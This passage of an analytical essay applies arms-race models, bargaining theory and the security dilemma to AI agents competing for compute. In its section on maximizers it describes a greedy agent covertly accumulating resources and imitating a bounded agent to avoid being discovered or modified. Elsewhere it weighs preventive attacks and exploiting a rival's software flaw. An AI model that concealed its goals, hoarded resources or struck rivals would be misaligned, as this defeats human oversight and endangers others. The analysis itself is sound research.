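x and y are the two sides' arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast they are growing. The first term is each side's reaction to the other's arms. The second, which Richardson called fatigue, is the drag from the burden of the arms a side already has. The constants g and h are grievances, which include anything that would make a side arm even if the other had nothing. For AI agents, x and y could be units of compute, fatigue could be the cost of electricity and worn-out chips, and g and h could reflect the protection each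 agent wants against accidents and other hazards unrelated to its rival.

The first side stops building when x = (k/a)y + g/a. So for every extra unit the other side holds, it eventually wants k/a more units of its own. The second side wants l/b more for every extra unit held by the first. The race settles down if the product of these two numbers is less than 1, which is the same as

ab > kl.

Both stockpiles keep growing unless fatigue outweighs reaction. Richardson thought this growth could lead to war, and Smith adds that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead.

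In a simple case, one agent adds 10 units of compute, and each agent then answers every increase by the other with r times as much. If r is 0.6, the second agent adds 6 units, the first answers with 3.6, the second with 2.16, and so on. In total, the first agent adds 10/(1 − r²) units, or about 15.6, and the second adds r times that, or about 9.4.

If r is 1.1, the increases keep growing, from 10 to 11, 12.1, 13.3 and so on. If 1,000 more units are available to the two agents, the supply runs out at the 26th increase. With 10,000 units, it runs out at the 49th, so ten times the supply lasts less than twice as long.

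If each agent answers the other's increase with r times as much, the race spirals once r reaches 1. Below 1 the totals level off, but they can still be large. At r = 0.95, if the first agent starts by adding 10 units, it eventually adds about 103 in total and the second adds about 97. One agent can also prevent a spiral by responding less. If one answers each increase with 1.1 times as much and the other with only 0.8 times as much, the product is 0.88, which is below 1, so the totals still level off.

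Stability is harder to achieve with more agents. Smith mentions that among three countries, each pair may be stable while the three together are not. Suppose three agents each add 0.6 units for every unit that either of the others adds (r = 0.6). When one adds 10 units, the other two add 6 each, or 12 in total. In the next round all three respond, and together they add 14.4. Each round is 1.2 times as large as the last, although with any two of these agents alone the rounds would shrink. In general, n such agents are stable only if r is below 1/(n − 1), so eleven agents would need r below 0.1.

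This calculation assumes that each agent prepares to face all the others at once. Jervis thought it nearly impossible for every state to be able to hold off several neighbors alone, so states could all be secure only if each expected to have allies and face few enemies. Churchill, as head of the British navy, lacked that confidence and wanted Britain to allow for warships that small countries were buying, because someone might use them against it.

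The evidence for the equations is weak. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the equations predict for an unstable race. But spending can also grow exponentially for domestic reasons, or because both sides are responding to a third. Smith concludes that there is limited evidence of stable relationships of this kind in military spending data. India and Pakistan fitted the equations better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Similarly, two AI agents whose stockpiles grow together might be responding to each other, or might both be buying chips because chips have become cheap. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations are more useful for working out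 when matching would lead to a spiral than for predicting that anyone will match.

### What determines the size of the reply

Jervis expected each reply to be smaller than the last if defense has the advantage and states' security requirements are reasonable. The second condition matters a great deal for agents like the archive's guardian.

The model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* provides a way to put numbers on this. It adds a multiplier, m, to the simple contest success function:

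attacker's chance of winning = mA / (mA + D).

When m is 1, equal forces have equal chances. When m is 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance, so defense has the advantage. Suppose a defender will tolerate a chance s of losing if attacked. It then needs D = mA(1 − s)/s, which means that it answers each extra unit on the other side with

r = m(1 − s)/s.

| Chance of losing the agent will tolerate | r when m = 1/3 |
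|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 1% | 33 |

The technology is the same in every row, and it favors defense by three to one. Two agents that would accept an even chance of losing soon stop building, while two that insist on no more than a 10 percent chance answer each other's increases with ones three times as large. France after the First World War was closer to the second kind. It saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did, and in the first years it was willing to give up more for its security, so it kept a larger army. Jervis thinks France's high requirements may have provoked hostility in the 1920s, though he also warns that low requirements can leave a state with too few arms when an aggressor appears.

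The calculation assumes that every unit of compute can be used for both attack and defense. If an agent could prove that only a tenth of its compute could be used for attack, its rival's r would fall from 3 to 0.3, and if both agents could prove this, the race would settle. The calculation also considers only the ratio of the two stockpiles. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right that defenders with enough resources can cover every route of attack, r would fall as the stockpiles grew, and the race might stop by itself, though possibly only once the stockpiles were very large.

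A bounded goal doesn't prevent a spiral. In Richardson's equations, the size of an agent's task affects g, and therefore g/a, the amount the agent would want if its rival had nothing. But g doesn't appear in the condition for stability, ab > kl, so a smaller task lowers the level at which a stable race settles without making an unstable race stable. To stabilize the race, an agent would have to react less to its rival or feel the burden of its stockpile more.

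A bounded agent might feel that burden less than a state does. Jervis observed that states with pressing needs at home are slower to arm, because the money has other uses. An agent that has already provided for its task has few other uses for additional compute. Its spare chips could also earn money, unlike tanks. Suppose an agent's reaction coefficient k is 0.06 and its fatigue coefficient a is 0.1, so it eventually adds 0.6 units for each unit its rival adds. If renting out idle chips covers half the burden, a falls to 0.05 and the agent eventually adds 1.2 units instead.

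### Does a stronger offense always mean larger stockpiles?

The formula for r suggests that it does, because r rises in proportion to m, but the formula describes agents that only want to deter each other. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two identical states that also decide whether to attack, which makes the answer more complicated.

To stay at peace, each state has to arm enough to deter an attack, and the amount it needs rises with m. Once m is high enough, no amount within their means is enough, and war becomes the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side would do better by changing its plans. If defense still has some advantage at that point, the states arm more as m rises towards 1 and less once it passes 1.

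This happens because the size of a state's forces matters most when the balance between offense and defense is close to neutral. With equal forces and m = 1, the attacker has a 50 percent chance of winning, and doubling its forces raises that to 67 percent. If m is 9, its chance is already 90 percent, and doubling its forces raises it only to 95. Being the attacker then matters more than having the larger force, so a state gains little by building up. The model's states are therefore worst off when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they need large forces to keep the peace and any wars are longer and more destructive.

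So a stronger offense doesn't always mean larger stockpiles. But stockpiles shrink only where the agents are already fighting, which offers little reassurance to an agent guarding an archive. The model measures the combined welfare of both states, including the one that the war eliminates. The decline also depends on impatience, and an agent with a task that lasts a century could be very patient. States that care about the distant future as much as the present spend everything they have on arms in any war equilibrium, so their stockpiles don't shrink and their welfare doesn't recover.

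The model also implies that a race that has settled can still lead to war. Suppose an agent spends 40 percent of its annual income on guarding against its only rival. Eliminating the rival would free that money permanently. Peace leaves the agent 60 percent of its income for other uses, while victory would leave it all of its income and defeat would leave it nothing. Leaving aside the cost of the war and anything it might capture, the agent therefore gains by attacking if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. If guarding took only 10 percent, it would need a chance above 90 percent. After Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified Japan in 1590, he had a huge army and no rivals left to fight at home. He could pay for the army indefinitely, disband it or use it, and in 1592 he invaded Korea. Hideyoshi was hardly a security seeker, but a costly peace could also tempt an agent that is. The temptation disappears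 if war is so destructive that even certain victory would be worse than peace.

### How could an agent show restraint?

If agents that accumulate resources out of fear could prove that fear was their only motive, others could safely hold back. Saying so isn't enough, because a greedy agent would say the same. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied costly signals, which are actions that a peaceful state would be willing to take but a greedy one would not. Suppose an agent can scrap 30 units of compute that it could use to attack its neighbor. A peaceful agent would lose 2 points of value by scrapping them and gain 5 from its neighbor's trust, so it should go ahead. A greedy agent would also gain 5, but it should keep the compute because it was counting on it for an attack and would lose 10. If the agent does scrap the compute, its neighbor can infer that it is peaceful.

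The example works because the greedy agent would lose more than the peaceful one by taking the same action. Often the peaceful agent also takes a risk, since it has less to defend itself with if its neighbor turns out to be greedy. Jervis described some ways to keep such risks small. Two sides can break a large exchange into many small ones, so that neither loses much if the other cheats and each can see how the other behaved last time. One side can also make the other less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened sites, since a state that doesn't fear a surprise attack has less reason to launch one. But the other side may use its new safety as a shield for aggression elsewhere.

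Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and the balance between them is neutral. A peaceful state can then exchange offensive forces for defensive ones and stay equally safe, whereas a greedy state would lose its means of expansion. On this account, reassurance is easier under a neutral balance than in Jervis's doubly stable world, where defense has the advantage and looks different from offense. When defense has a large advantage, greedy states buy defensive forces too, so having them proves little. A state must then make a large concession to reveal its motives, and large concessions are dangerous. When offense has the advantage, a state that gives up offensive forces may be unable to protect itself.

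This narrows the conditions under which reassurance could stop a race that has already begun, though that matters less in the doubly stable world, where agents are safe anyway and have less need to know each other's motives. General-purpose compute doesn't meet the first condition, so an agent would do better to make concessions with things whose use is easier to recognize, for example by replacing mobile robots with ones bolted to the floor. In the model of the costs of anarchy, additional forces also have their greatest effect when the balance is neutral, so agents might be most reluctant to disarm where it would be safest to show their motives.

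### Promises by an agent that is pulling ahead

The agent with 200 units may want to reassure its neighbor about what it will do once it is even stronger. Patell and Guest (2026) study this problem for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. An adversary that was not convinced might attack before the United States gained that advantage.

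In their game, a state that is about to become dominant is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a war now or wait. Suppose the rising state would lose 10 in a war, and that exploiting its later dominance would gain a restrained state nothing and an aggressive one 50. If the signal is a sunk cost, such as burned money, the restrained state will burn up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive state will burn up to 60, because it avoids the war and also gets to exploit its dominance. It can therefore match any payment the restrained state would make, so the rival learns nothing from the signal. The opposite was true in the example of the scrapped compute, where the greedy agent would lose more by scrapping compute than it would gain from being trusted.

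A penalty can work if the state incurs it only when it breaks its promise. If the penalty is more than 50, even the aggressive state will keep its word, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of state it faces. The usual penalty among states is damage to their reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt this would be large enough. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a dominant state may not care what other states think. An AI agent may have no voters, and its reputation matters only while it needs the other agents.

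Losing a deposit is a more concrete penalty. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could keep many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, its hosts could seize or destroy them. This idea suits AI agents unusually well. The agent that doubled its compute could keep the new 100 units at a third agent's site and still use them to check its archive. It would lose them if it attacked. But it would have to trust the third agent not to take them anyway, since under anarchy no court could force their return. The agent could tolerate that risk if its archive would survive without the extra compute, which is one reason to deposit reserves rather than essentials.

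Patell and Guest also point out that a deposit that is large today may become trivial to an actor as it grows richer. If the gains from aggression grow from 50 to 500, a deposit of 60 would no longer deter aggression. They add that a powerful aggressor might steal its deposit back, although it would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

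They also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Each side would have an incentive to deceive such a weapon about whether an attack was under way. A weapon that won't work outside a certain area is more promising, since it only has to detect its own location. An equivalent for AI agents would be a repair robot that shuts down when it leaves its owner's site, provided that others could check that the owner hadn't removed the restriction or built other robots without it.

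A promise can prevent an attack even if it is only partly convincing. In the game, a rival that would lose 100 if the other side exploited its dominance, and 30 in a war now, prefers war only if it thinks exploitation is more than 30 percent likely. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that dominance is technically possible, an 80 percent chance that the other side will achieve it if so, and a 60 percent chance that the other side would then exploit it. Multiplying these gives about a 38 percent chance of exploitation, so the rival attacks. If a promise lowers the 60 percent to 40 percent, the overall chance falls to about 26 percent, and the rival waits. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much more feasible when adversaries are uncertain than when they are sure of the worst outcome.

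Changing intentions may be the hardest problem for AI agents. States change their leaders, and leaders may want different things once they have more power. Someone could modify an agent's goal overnight, or the agent could build a successor that had made no promises. Evidence of what an agent wants today would then be a poor guide to what it or its successor will do later. A deposit gives more lasting assurance, provided that the host may seize it after any attack that uses the agent's resources, even if the agent that made the promise has since changed its goal or been replaced.

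## What do a few unbounded maximizers change?

In a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?", the political scientist Randall Schweller argued that if every state wanted only to keep what it had, there would be nothing to fight about, just as the idea of security would have no meaning in a world that had never known crime. States do arm and fight, so on his account some of them must be greedy, and a state that arms against a greedy neighbor is responding to a real enemy rather than a security dilemma.

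Applied to AI agents, the objection is that bounded agents that already have what they need have no reason to fight one another. On this view, if they stockpile against each other anyway, one of them must be an unbounded maximizer, and the remedy is to find it.

Glaser replied in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that uncertainty about motives is enough, even if nobody is greedy. Thomas Hobbes made the same point in the seventeenth century. In a passage that the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström quote in *Causes of War* (2024), he granted that the wicked might be fewer than the righteous, but wrote that "because we cannot distinguish them, there is a necessity of suspecting".

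Glaser added that even certainty about a neighbor's motives might not be enough, because a state that wants only security may still start a war if it is frightened. An agent can therefore relax only if it knows that its neighbor is bounded and doesn't fear it. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) goes further and concludes that great powers are always in the dilemma, which almost always makes them compete.

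Schweller still has a point, because agents suspect greed only if they think it is possible. If every agent knew that maximizers could not exist, and knew that the others knew it, most of the fear would disappear. So it matters how likely a maximizer has to be before bounded agents stop restraining themselves.

### How much suspicion is too much?

The payoffs from the Stag Hunt can serve again: 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for accumulating while the other agent restrains itself, and 2 when both accumulate. An agent that restrains itself while the other accumulates gets −L, so L measures how much exploitation hurts. If q is the chance that the other agent accumulates, the hunters' threshold becomes a limit on q, and restraint is better when

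q < 1 / (3 + L).

At L = 0, a bounded agent tolerates a one in three chance of meeting an accumulator. At L = 10 it tolerates about 8 percent, and at L = 97 it tolerates 1 percent. An agent that can restore everything from backups might be near L = 0, while one guarding an irreplaceable archive is probably closer to L = 97.

The chance q covers every agent that accumulates, whatever its reason. If 2 percent of agents are maximizers and all the bounded ones restrain themselves, q is 2 percent, and an agent with L = 10 should restrain itself too. But if 6 percent of the bounded agents accumulate out of fear, q rises to about 7.9 percent, just over the limit, even though the number of maximizers hasn't changed.

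A maximizer can also make accumulation more valuable to security seekers. Glaser notes that one facing a greedy adversary gains a reason to expand, since whatever it takes from anyone makes it stronger against that adversary. Suppose this raises the payoff for accumulating against a restrained neighbor from 3 to 3.8. At L = 10, the agent now restrains itself only if the chance of meeting an accumulator is 1.6 percent or less. If the payoff rises above 4, the agent accumulates no matter what it expects its neighbor to do, and the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Glaser reports that some game theorists dislike this formulation because they think payoffs shouldn't depend on who the adversary is, and he agrees that a game with several periods would be better.

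Restraint is much harder to justify in larger groups, because they are more likely to include a maximizer. If each agent independently has a 2 percent chance of being one, a member of a group of 50 faces a probability of 1 − 0.98^49, or about 63 percent, that at least one of the others is a maximizer. If a single accumulator can do the full damage, restraint isn't worthwhile in such a group even at L = 0. At L = 10, it is worthwhile only in groups with at most three other agents. For it to be worthwhile at L = 10 in a group of 50, maximizers would have to be rarer than about one in 600.

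Both assumptions are open to doubt. Fifty agents that run the same model probably have the same kind of goal, so there might be a 2 percent chance that all of them are maximizers and a 98 percent chance that none is. An agent with L = 10 could then restrain itself regardless of group size. One maximizer among fifty equally powerful agents may also be too weak to do the full damage to any of them, particularly if the others help each other.

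### How fear spreads from the few to the many

In these calculations, all bounded agents are alike. If maximizers are rare enough, each bounded agent can see that restraint is in its interest and expect the others to see this too. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that this reassurance can fail completely when the actors differ from each other, however rare the greedy ones are.

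In their model, two actors decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Building costs an actor c, which varies from one actor to the next, and each knows only its own. An actor that doesn't build while the other does loses d. An actor that builds alone gains μ, and if neither builds, both get zero. An actor whose cost is below μ will build whatever it expects the other to do. Baliga and Sjöström call this a dominant strategy type, and it corresponds to the unbounded maximizer. All the others would prefer that neither side built. An actor that puts the chance of the other building at p will build if

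c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, d is 12 and μ is 0.1. The 1 percent of agents with costs below 0.1 are maximizers, and they build. Every agent knows this, so every agent puts p at 1 percent or more. At that risk, building makes sense for any agent with a cost below 0.219, so the bounded agents with the lowest costs also build, and the total rises to 2.2 percent. Every agent can work this out too, so p rises to 2.2 percent, agents with costs up to 0.36 build, and the total reaches 3.6 percent. The total then rises to 5.3 percent and 7.3 percent, and by the eighteenth round every agent builds.

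Each agent works through all eighteen steps in its reasoning before making its only choice. It then builds, even though 99% of the agents would have preferred that nobody build.

The result depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the share of actors with a cost of c or less, the condition is

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

This result holds when costs are spread evenly, as they are here, but fails when few agents have low costs. Suppose 1 percent are still maximizers but nearly all the rest have costs above 5. After the first round, building makes sense for agents with costs up to 0.219, but almost no agents have costs between 0.1 and 5, so the fear spreads no further.

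The model also assumes that d is larger than anyone's cost, so every agent would build if it were sure the other was building. If good backups reduced d from 12 to 8, agents with costs above 8 would never build, and the spread would stop at just under 5 percent of agents.

Bounded AI agents may be unusually exposed to this kind of contagion because spare chips are only a small burden to them. Small burdens would then be common, as the multiplier condition requires. Copies of one model running on similar hardware would be safer, provided the burden on them was large and everyone knew it.

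Baliga and Sjöström show that the contagion can't happen if everyone knows one side's preferences. Suppose agent A's cost of building is 5 and agent B knows it. B has no reason to fear A, so B builds only if it is a maximizer. A then faces only a 1 percent risk that B will build, which is far too small to justify a cost of 5. If either agent could prove its goal and costs, perhaps by opening its code to inspection, it would protect both of them.

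Baliga and Sjöström's later survey describes the same process for attacks, called the Hobbesian trap. Where striking first gives an advantage, a few committed aggressors lead the most nervous security seekers to strike, which leads the next most nervous to strike, and so on. The survey also describes a way out of the trap, which requires that committed aggressors be rare enough and that each side can see whether the other has mobilized before deciding whether to attack. The calmest security seekers will then risk not mobilizing, which keeps the peace with any other security seeker but may be disastrous against an aggressor.

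### Maximizers that behave like bounded agents

A maximizer can accumulate covertly. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, its neighbors together have 900, and its chance of winning a conflict equals its share of the total. It has a 10 percent chance if it fights them all now and a 60 percent chance if it waits until it has 600 of the 1,000 units. Even with a 30 percent risk that someone discovers or modifies it in the meantime, waiting gives it a 42 percent chance of winning. It can grow while it waits because bounded agents stockpile too, and others may take its purchases for precautions.

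Hitler did something like this in the 1930s. In 1935 he signed an accord that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. The British found his true strength hard to judge but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Baliga and Sjöström quote his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, looking back in 1940: "They left us alone and let us slip through the risky zone".

Observed restraint is much weaker evidence that an agent is bounded if some maximizers imitate bounded agents. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of being a maximizer, and once a month it has an opportunity to take spare compute from a neighbor. A maximizer that isn't imitating would take it half the time, and a bounded agent never would. If no maximizers imitate, six months without a theft lowers the chance that the agent is a maximizer to about 0.03 percent. If half of them do, the chance never falls below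 about 1 percent, which is still slightly too high for an agent with L = 97 that can't reverse its decision later.

An agent's good behavior is stronger evidence about its goals when it could have gained by behaving badly. An agent that held 600 of the 1,000 units and left its neighbors alone would have passed up the opportunity that an imitator was waiting for. But its neighbors can observe this only if they first let it become strong enough to defeat them.

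A maximizer that pretends to be bounded at least takes nothing from its neighbors while it keeps up the pretense. If they can keep it too weak to profit from dropping the pretense, it may keep behaving like a bounded agent indefinitely.

It is also possible for talk to prevent an arms race even though the greediest actors lie. In the 2004 model, suppose each side can announce that it is a dove or a hawk before choosing whether to build, and that the announcement costs nothing. All actors want the other side not to build, so one might expect all of them to say "dove" and nobody to learn anything. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which this doesn't happen:

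- "Normal" actors, with the highest costs, say "dove" and mean it.
- "Very tough" actors, including the maximizers, say "dove" and build anyway.
- "Fairly tough" actors, in between, say "hawk". They mostly want to do whatever the other side does, and this tells them what that will be.

Two actors who both say "hawk" recognize each other as fairly tough and don't build. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the normal actors hold back and the very tough ones build, so a normal actor that meets a very tough one suffers the full loss. But the fairly tough actors, who would have spread the fear, now say "hawk", so for normal actors, trusting anyone who says "dove" is worth the risk. If maximizers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

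This is one of several equilibria, and in another the two sides ignore what they hear. Talk also doesn't help when the decision is whether to attack and striking first gives a large advantage. Talk works by reducing fear, and an actor that would strike even a peaceful neighbor isn't acting out of fear.

### Coalitions and strong defenses

Bounded agents could defend themselves jointly. If a maximizer with 500 units attacks a coalition of 49 agents with 100 units each, it wins about 9 percent of the time, again assuming that its chance of winning equals its share of the total. The coalition could also lower L for each member by promising to replace what an exploited member loses. If this reduced L from 97 to 10, each member could tolerate an 8 percent chance of meeting an accumulator instead of 1 percent.

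Some historical evidence supports this. Rendall (2022) notes in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* that coalitions have repeatedly defeated states that tried to dominate their neighbors. An actor that joins the aggressor risks becoming its next victim. It might take that risk for a share of the gains, but a bounded agent that already has enough doesn't want them. Rendall observes that most voters similarly value what they have over what they could win, so they reward leaders who oppose aggressors.

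A coalition has to form first, though. Each agent would prefer to let the others fight, and if only five of the 49 do, the maximizer wins half the time. The members also have to agree on which agent is the maximizer, which is difficult until late because a maximizer can imitate a bounded agent. And a coalition strong enough to defeat a maximizer could also defeat any bounded agent outside it. Alliances can be offensive and destabilizing as well as defensive, as Baliga and Sjöström mention in their survey, so outsiders may reasonably form their own.

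If defense has a large enough advantage, bounded agents may not need to identify maximizers or join forces. In the threshold calculation, suppose an agent that restrains itself is as safe against an accumulator as one that accumulates. Restraint against an accumulator then yields 2, so L is −2 and the threshold is 1. A bounded agent can therefore restrain itself even if it is certain that its neighbor is a maximizer.

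This safety may not last, because maximizers keep growing. If defense has a three-to-one advantage, an attacker of equal size wins 25 percent of the time. If the attacker then grows tenfold and the defender does not grow, the attacker wins 77 percent of the time. Under these conditions, bounded agents could tolerate a maximizer only if something limited its growth or they grew too.

Even when agents have identified a maximizer, the best response isn't obvious. A maximizer could well be insecure as well as greedy, since losing its resources would set back its goal. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser allows that restraint towards a state that is both greedy and insecure may sometimes work, because the benefit of making it less afraid could outweigh the harm to the restrained side of being weaker.

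### Are real systems likely to be unbounded maximizers?

The maximizer in these arguments keeps one open-ended goal for a long time, and while it imitates a bounded agent, it must also avoid acting on that goal. There is limited evidence on whether current systems can do this. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, followed agents through long runs of simulated stock trading while other pressures pushed them away from their assigned goal. Drift occurred, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed so little that the test was too simple to measure its limits. The evaluation covered only goals given as instructions, which is how such agents usually get them, and not goals that a model might have acquired in training.

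More recent agents keep to their goals more reliably. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents the goal of maximizing profits for a fictional hedge fund and found that they held to it well even under pressure. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often adopted its drift and failed to correct it. The paper treats greater reliability as a risk as well as a benefit, because agents that lose track of their goals over long periods are poor at sustained deception, and more reliable agents would not have that limitation.

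Neither experiment found an agent that wanted unlimited resources. The hedge-fund agents had an open-ended goal because someone gave them one, and they could have been given a different one. It seems fair to doubt that most deployed agents would be unbounded maximizers. But a bounded agent's behavior depends on what it believes about the others. If it would lose 97 by misplaced trust, it needs to be at least 99 percent confident before trusting another agent, and the evidence so far couldn't justify that much confidence in an unfamiliar one.

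### Do agents that accumulate outlast the rest?

Even if designers build few maximizers, competition might favor them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states resemble firms in a market. Firms that fail to make a profit go bankrupt, and states that neglect their security decline or disappear, so the survivors behave as if they had pursued profit or security, whatever they intended. By the same reasoning, only agents that hoard resources would survive.

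Rendall thinks Waltz identified the wrong trait. Survival is easy for states, and countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage it. Remaining a great power is hard, and the states that do it tend to act as if they wanted as much influence as possible. Sweden was safer than Prussia but did much less to shape European politics. It stopped competing to be a great power after the seventeenth century and had three fairly quiet centuries, while Prussia kept expanding and came to dominate Germany, which twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned.

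On this view, maximizers could prevail without destroying anyone. Suppose they start with 2 percent of all resources and increase their holdings by 20 percent a year, while bounded agents keep what they have. After about 21 years, the maximizers hold half of all resources. Every bounded agent is still running, and maximizers may still be only 2 percent of the population, but the bounded agents now have to plan around them.

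Rendall also describes several limits to selection. Expansion can increase a state's influence for a while and then destroy it, as happened to Germany and Japan in the 1940s, when their aggression united stronger countries against them. Selection within a state can also oppose selection between states, because voters tend to choose leaders who keep them safe, so democracies pass up some wars that would have increased their influence. Worker-owned and worker-managed companies don't maximize profit, yet many survive for decades against competitors that do, perhaps because their workers are more committed. Developers and customers could similarly favor agents that stay within their tasks, and bounded agents might get electricity and hardware on better terms because others trust them. That advantage lasts only while people or other agents control those supplies.

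States rarely reproduce, and Rendall finds only one clear case, the United States, of a great power's colony becoming a great power itself. An AI agent can copy itself with its goal intact as many times as its hardware allows, so maximizers' share of the population could grow along with their share of resources. But selection also requires traits to stay reasonably stable. If a maximizer passes its resources to a successor with a different goal, they serve the successor's goal instead of its own.

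## Why might fast-improving agents fight now rather than later?

Two bounded agents might go to war even if each knew exactly what the other wanted, because one of them may expect to be weaker later. Political scientists arrived at this explanation while trying to understand why states fight despite the losses war brings.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that fighting destroys things both sides value. If the two sides can foresee roughly how a war would go, they should be able to agree on a division that reflects the likely outcome and avoid the destruction. He thought most accounts of war, including the security dilemma, didn't explain why they fail to do this. If one side arms until the other is frightened enough to attack, for example, we still need to know why the two didn't make a deal once they saw where this was leading.

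In his example, two players have $100 to divide. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

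p − c_A and p + c_B.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width equals the combined cost of the war, which is $40 here. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, A can demand more, but the range is still $40 wide, from $60 to $100.

Two sides can miss the range if they disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each will insist on at least $80. But they can also fail to reach a bargain when they agree about everything, because of a commitment problem. In a commitment problem, a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and, under anarchy, nobody can make that side keep its word.

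Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that fighting over something that can't be divided, such as an archive that either survives or doesn't, is also a commitment problem. The two players could draw lots for an indivisible $100 prize, with the same odds as the war, and each would expect $50 instead of $30 from fighting. They don't because the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

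### When one side is rising

A preventive attack is one made to avoid a future loss of relative power. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised not to push too hard there, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. On this account, a declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

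The same can happen between two AI agents that share a power plant. Suppose the plant yields 1 unit of value per period, and each agent values each period's output at 0.9 times the previous period's. Its present and future output is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 units. Each agent would lose 2 units of value in a war, and the winner would keep the plant permanently. One agent is improving, so its rival, the declining agent, would win with probability 0.60 today but only with probability q from tomorrow on.

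Attacking today is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to the declining agent and 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 to the rising agent. Both would therefore prefer a permanent agreement that gave the declining agent between 40 and 80 percent of the output.

Now suppose q is 0.3. From tomorrow, war will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to the declining agent, so its rival can keep the peace by leaving it 10 percent of the output. If the rival will concede no more than it must, the declining agent can't rely on a promise of 40 percent. The most the rival can offer is all of today's output, which makes peace worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the declining agent. That is less than it expects from fighting today, so it attacks.

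For any q of at least 0.2, the most that peace can be worth is

1 + 0.9(10q − 2) = 9q − 0.8.

This is less than 4 when q is below about 0.53, so a drop of 7 percentage points is enough to cause a war. Fearon's condition gives the same threshold. (If q is below 0.2, a later war wouldn't be worth fighting, so the declining agent gets nothing after today and peace is worth 1.)

Debs (2024) points out in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* that a rival that starts out weaker is in more danger. If the declining agent could win today with probability 0.80, attacking would be worth 6, and a drop of between 4 and 5 points would be enough to make it attack.

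### Powell's common mechanism

Powell wrote the condition for war in a more general form. To keep the peace, the rising side has to offer the declining side at least what it could get by fighting now. The rising side can offer everything available today. From tomorrow, it can credibly promise only what is left after it takes as much as it could then get by fighting. War follows if

value of attacking now > 1 + δ(B − M),

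where δ is the discount factor, B is the value of all the output, and M is what war will be worth to the rising side tomorrow. Powell rearranged this to show that bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus the two sides would save by not fighting.

In the power plant case, M is 10(1 − q) − 2, so the right-hand side is 9q + 2.8. That is less than 4 only if q is below about 0.13. If the rising agent lost nothing by fighting, the threshold would be 0.33. Powell's threshold is lower than 0.53 because he lets the rising agent give away everything it saves by avoiding war, whereas in the first calculation it keeps all of this.

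| q | Peace, if the rising agent concedes as little as it must | Peace, if it concedes as much as it credibly can | What the declining agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.6 | 8.2 | Waits |
| 0.50 | 3.7 | 7.3 | Depends on the bargaining |
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 5.5 | Depends on the bargaining |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.7 | Attacks |

The threshold is 0.53 for a declining agent that expects its rival to keep the savings from avoiding war. Between 0.13 and 0.53, a rival known to share those savings could still prevent the war.

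Powell found the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks, which are meant to forestall an attack thought to be imminent. Suppose that in the $100 example whoever strikes first wins 80 percent of the time. Striking first is then worth $60 to each player, and no division of $100 gives both of them $60. The problem is again a shift in power, because a player that chooses to talk lets the other strike first. Fearon notes that repeated dealings don't solve this, because a player that has been destroyed can't punish its attacker.

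Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, since Europe's armies had the same technology before July 1914 and were at peace. He thinks such an advantage more often makes war likelier by narrowing the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. If the first striker wins 65 percent of the time, each player needs at least $45 to refrain from attacking, so only splits that give each player between $45 and $55 are safe. An AI agent that knows of an unpatched flaw in its rival's software could have a much larger advantage than this.

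The third case is a dispute over something that brings future power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The islands were tiny, but the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. The two countries fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid.

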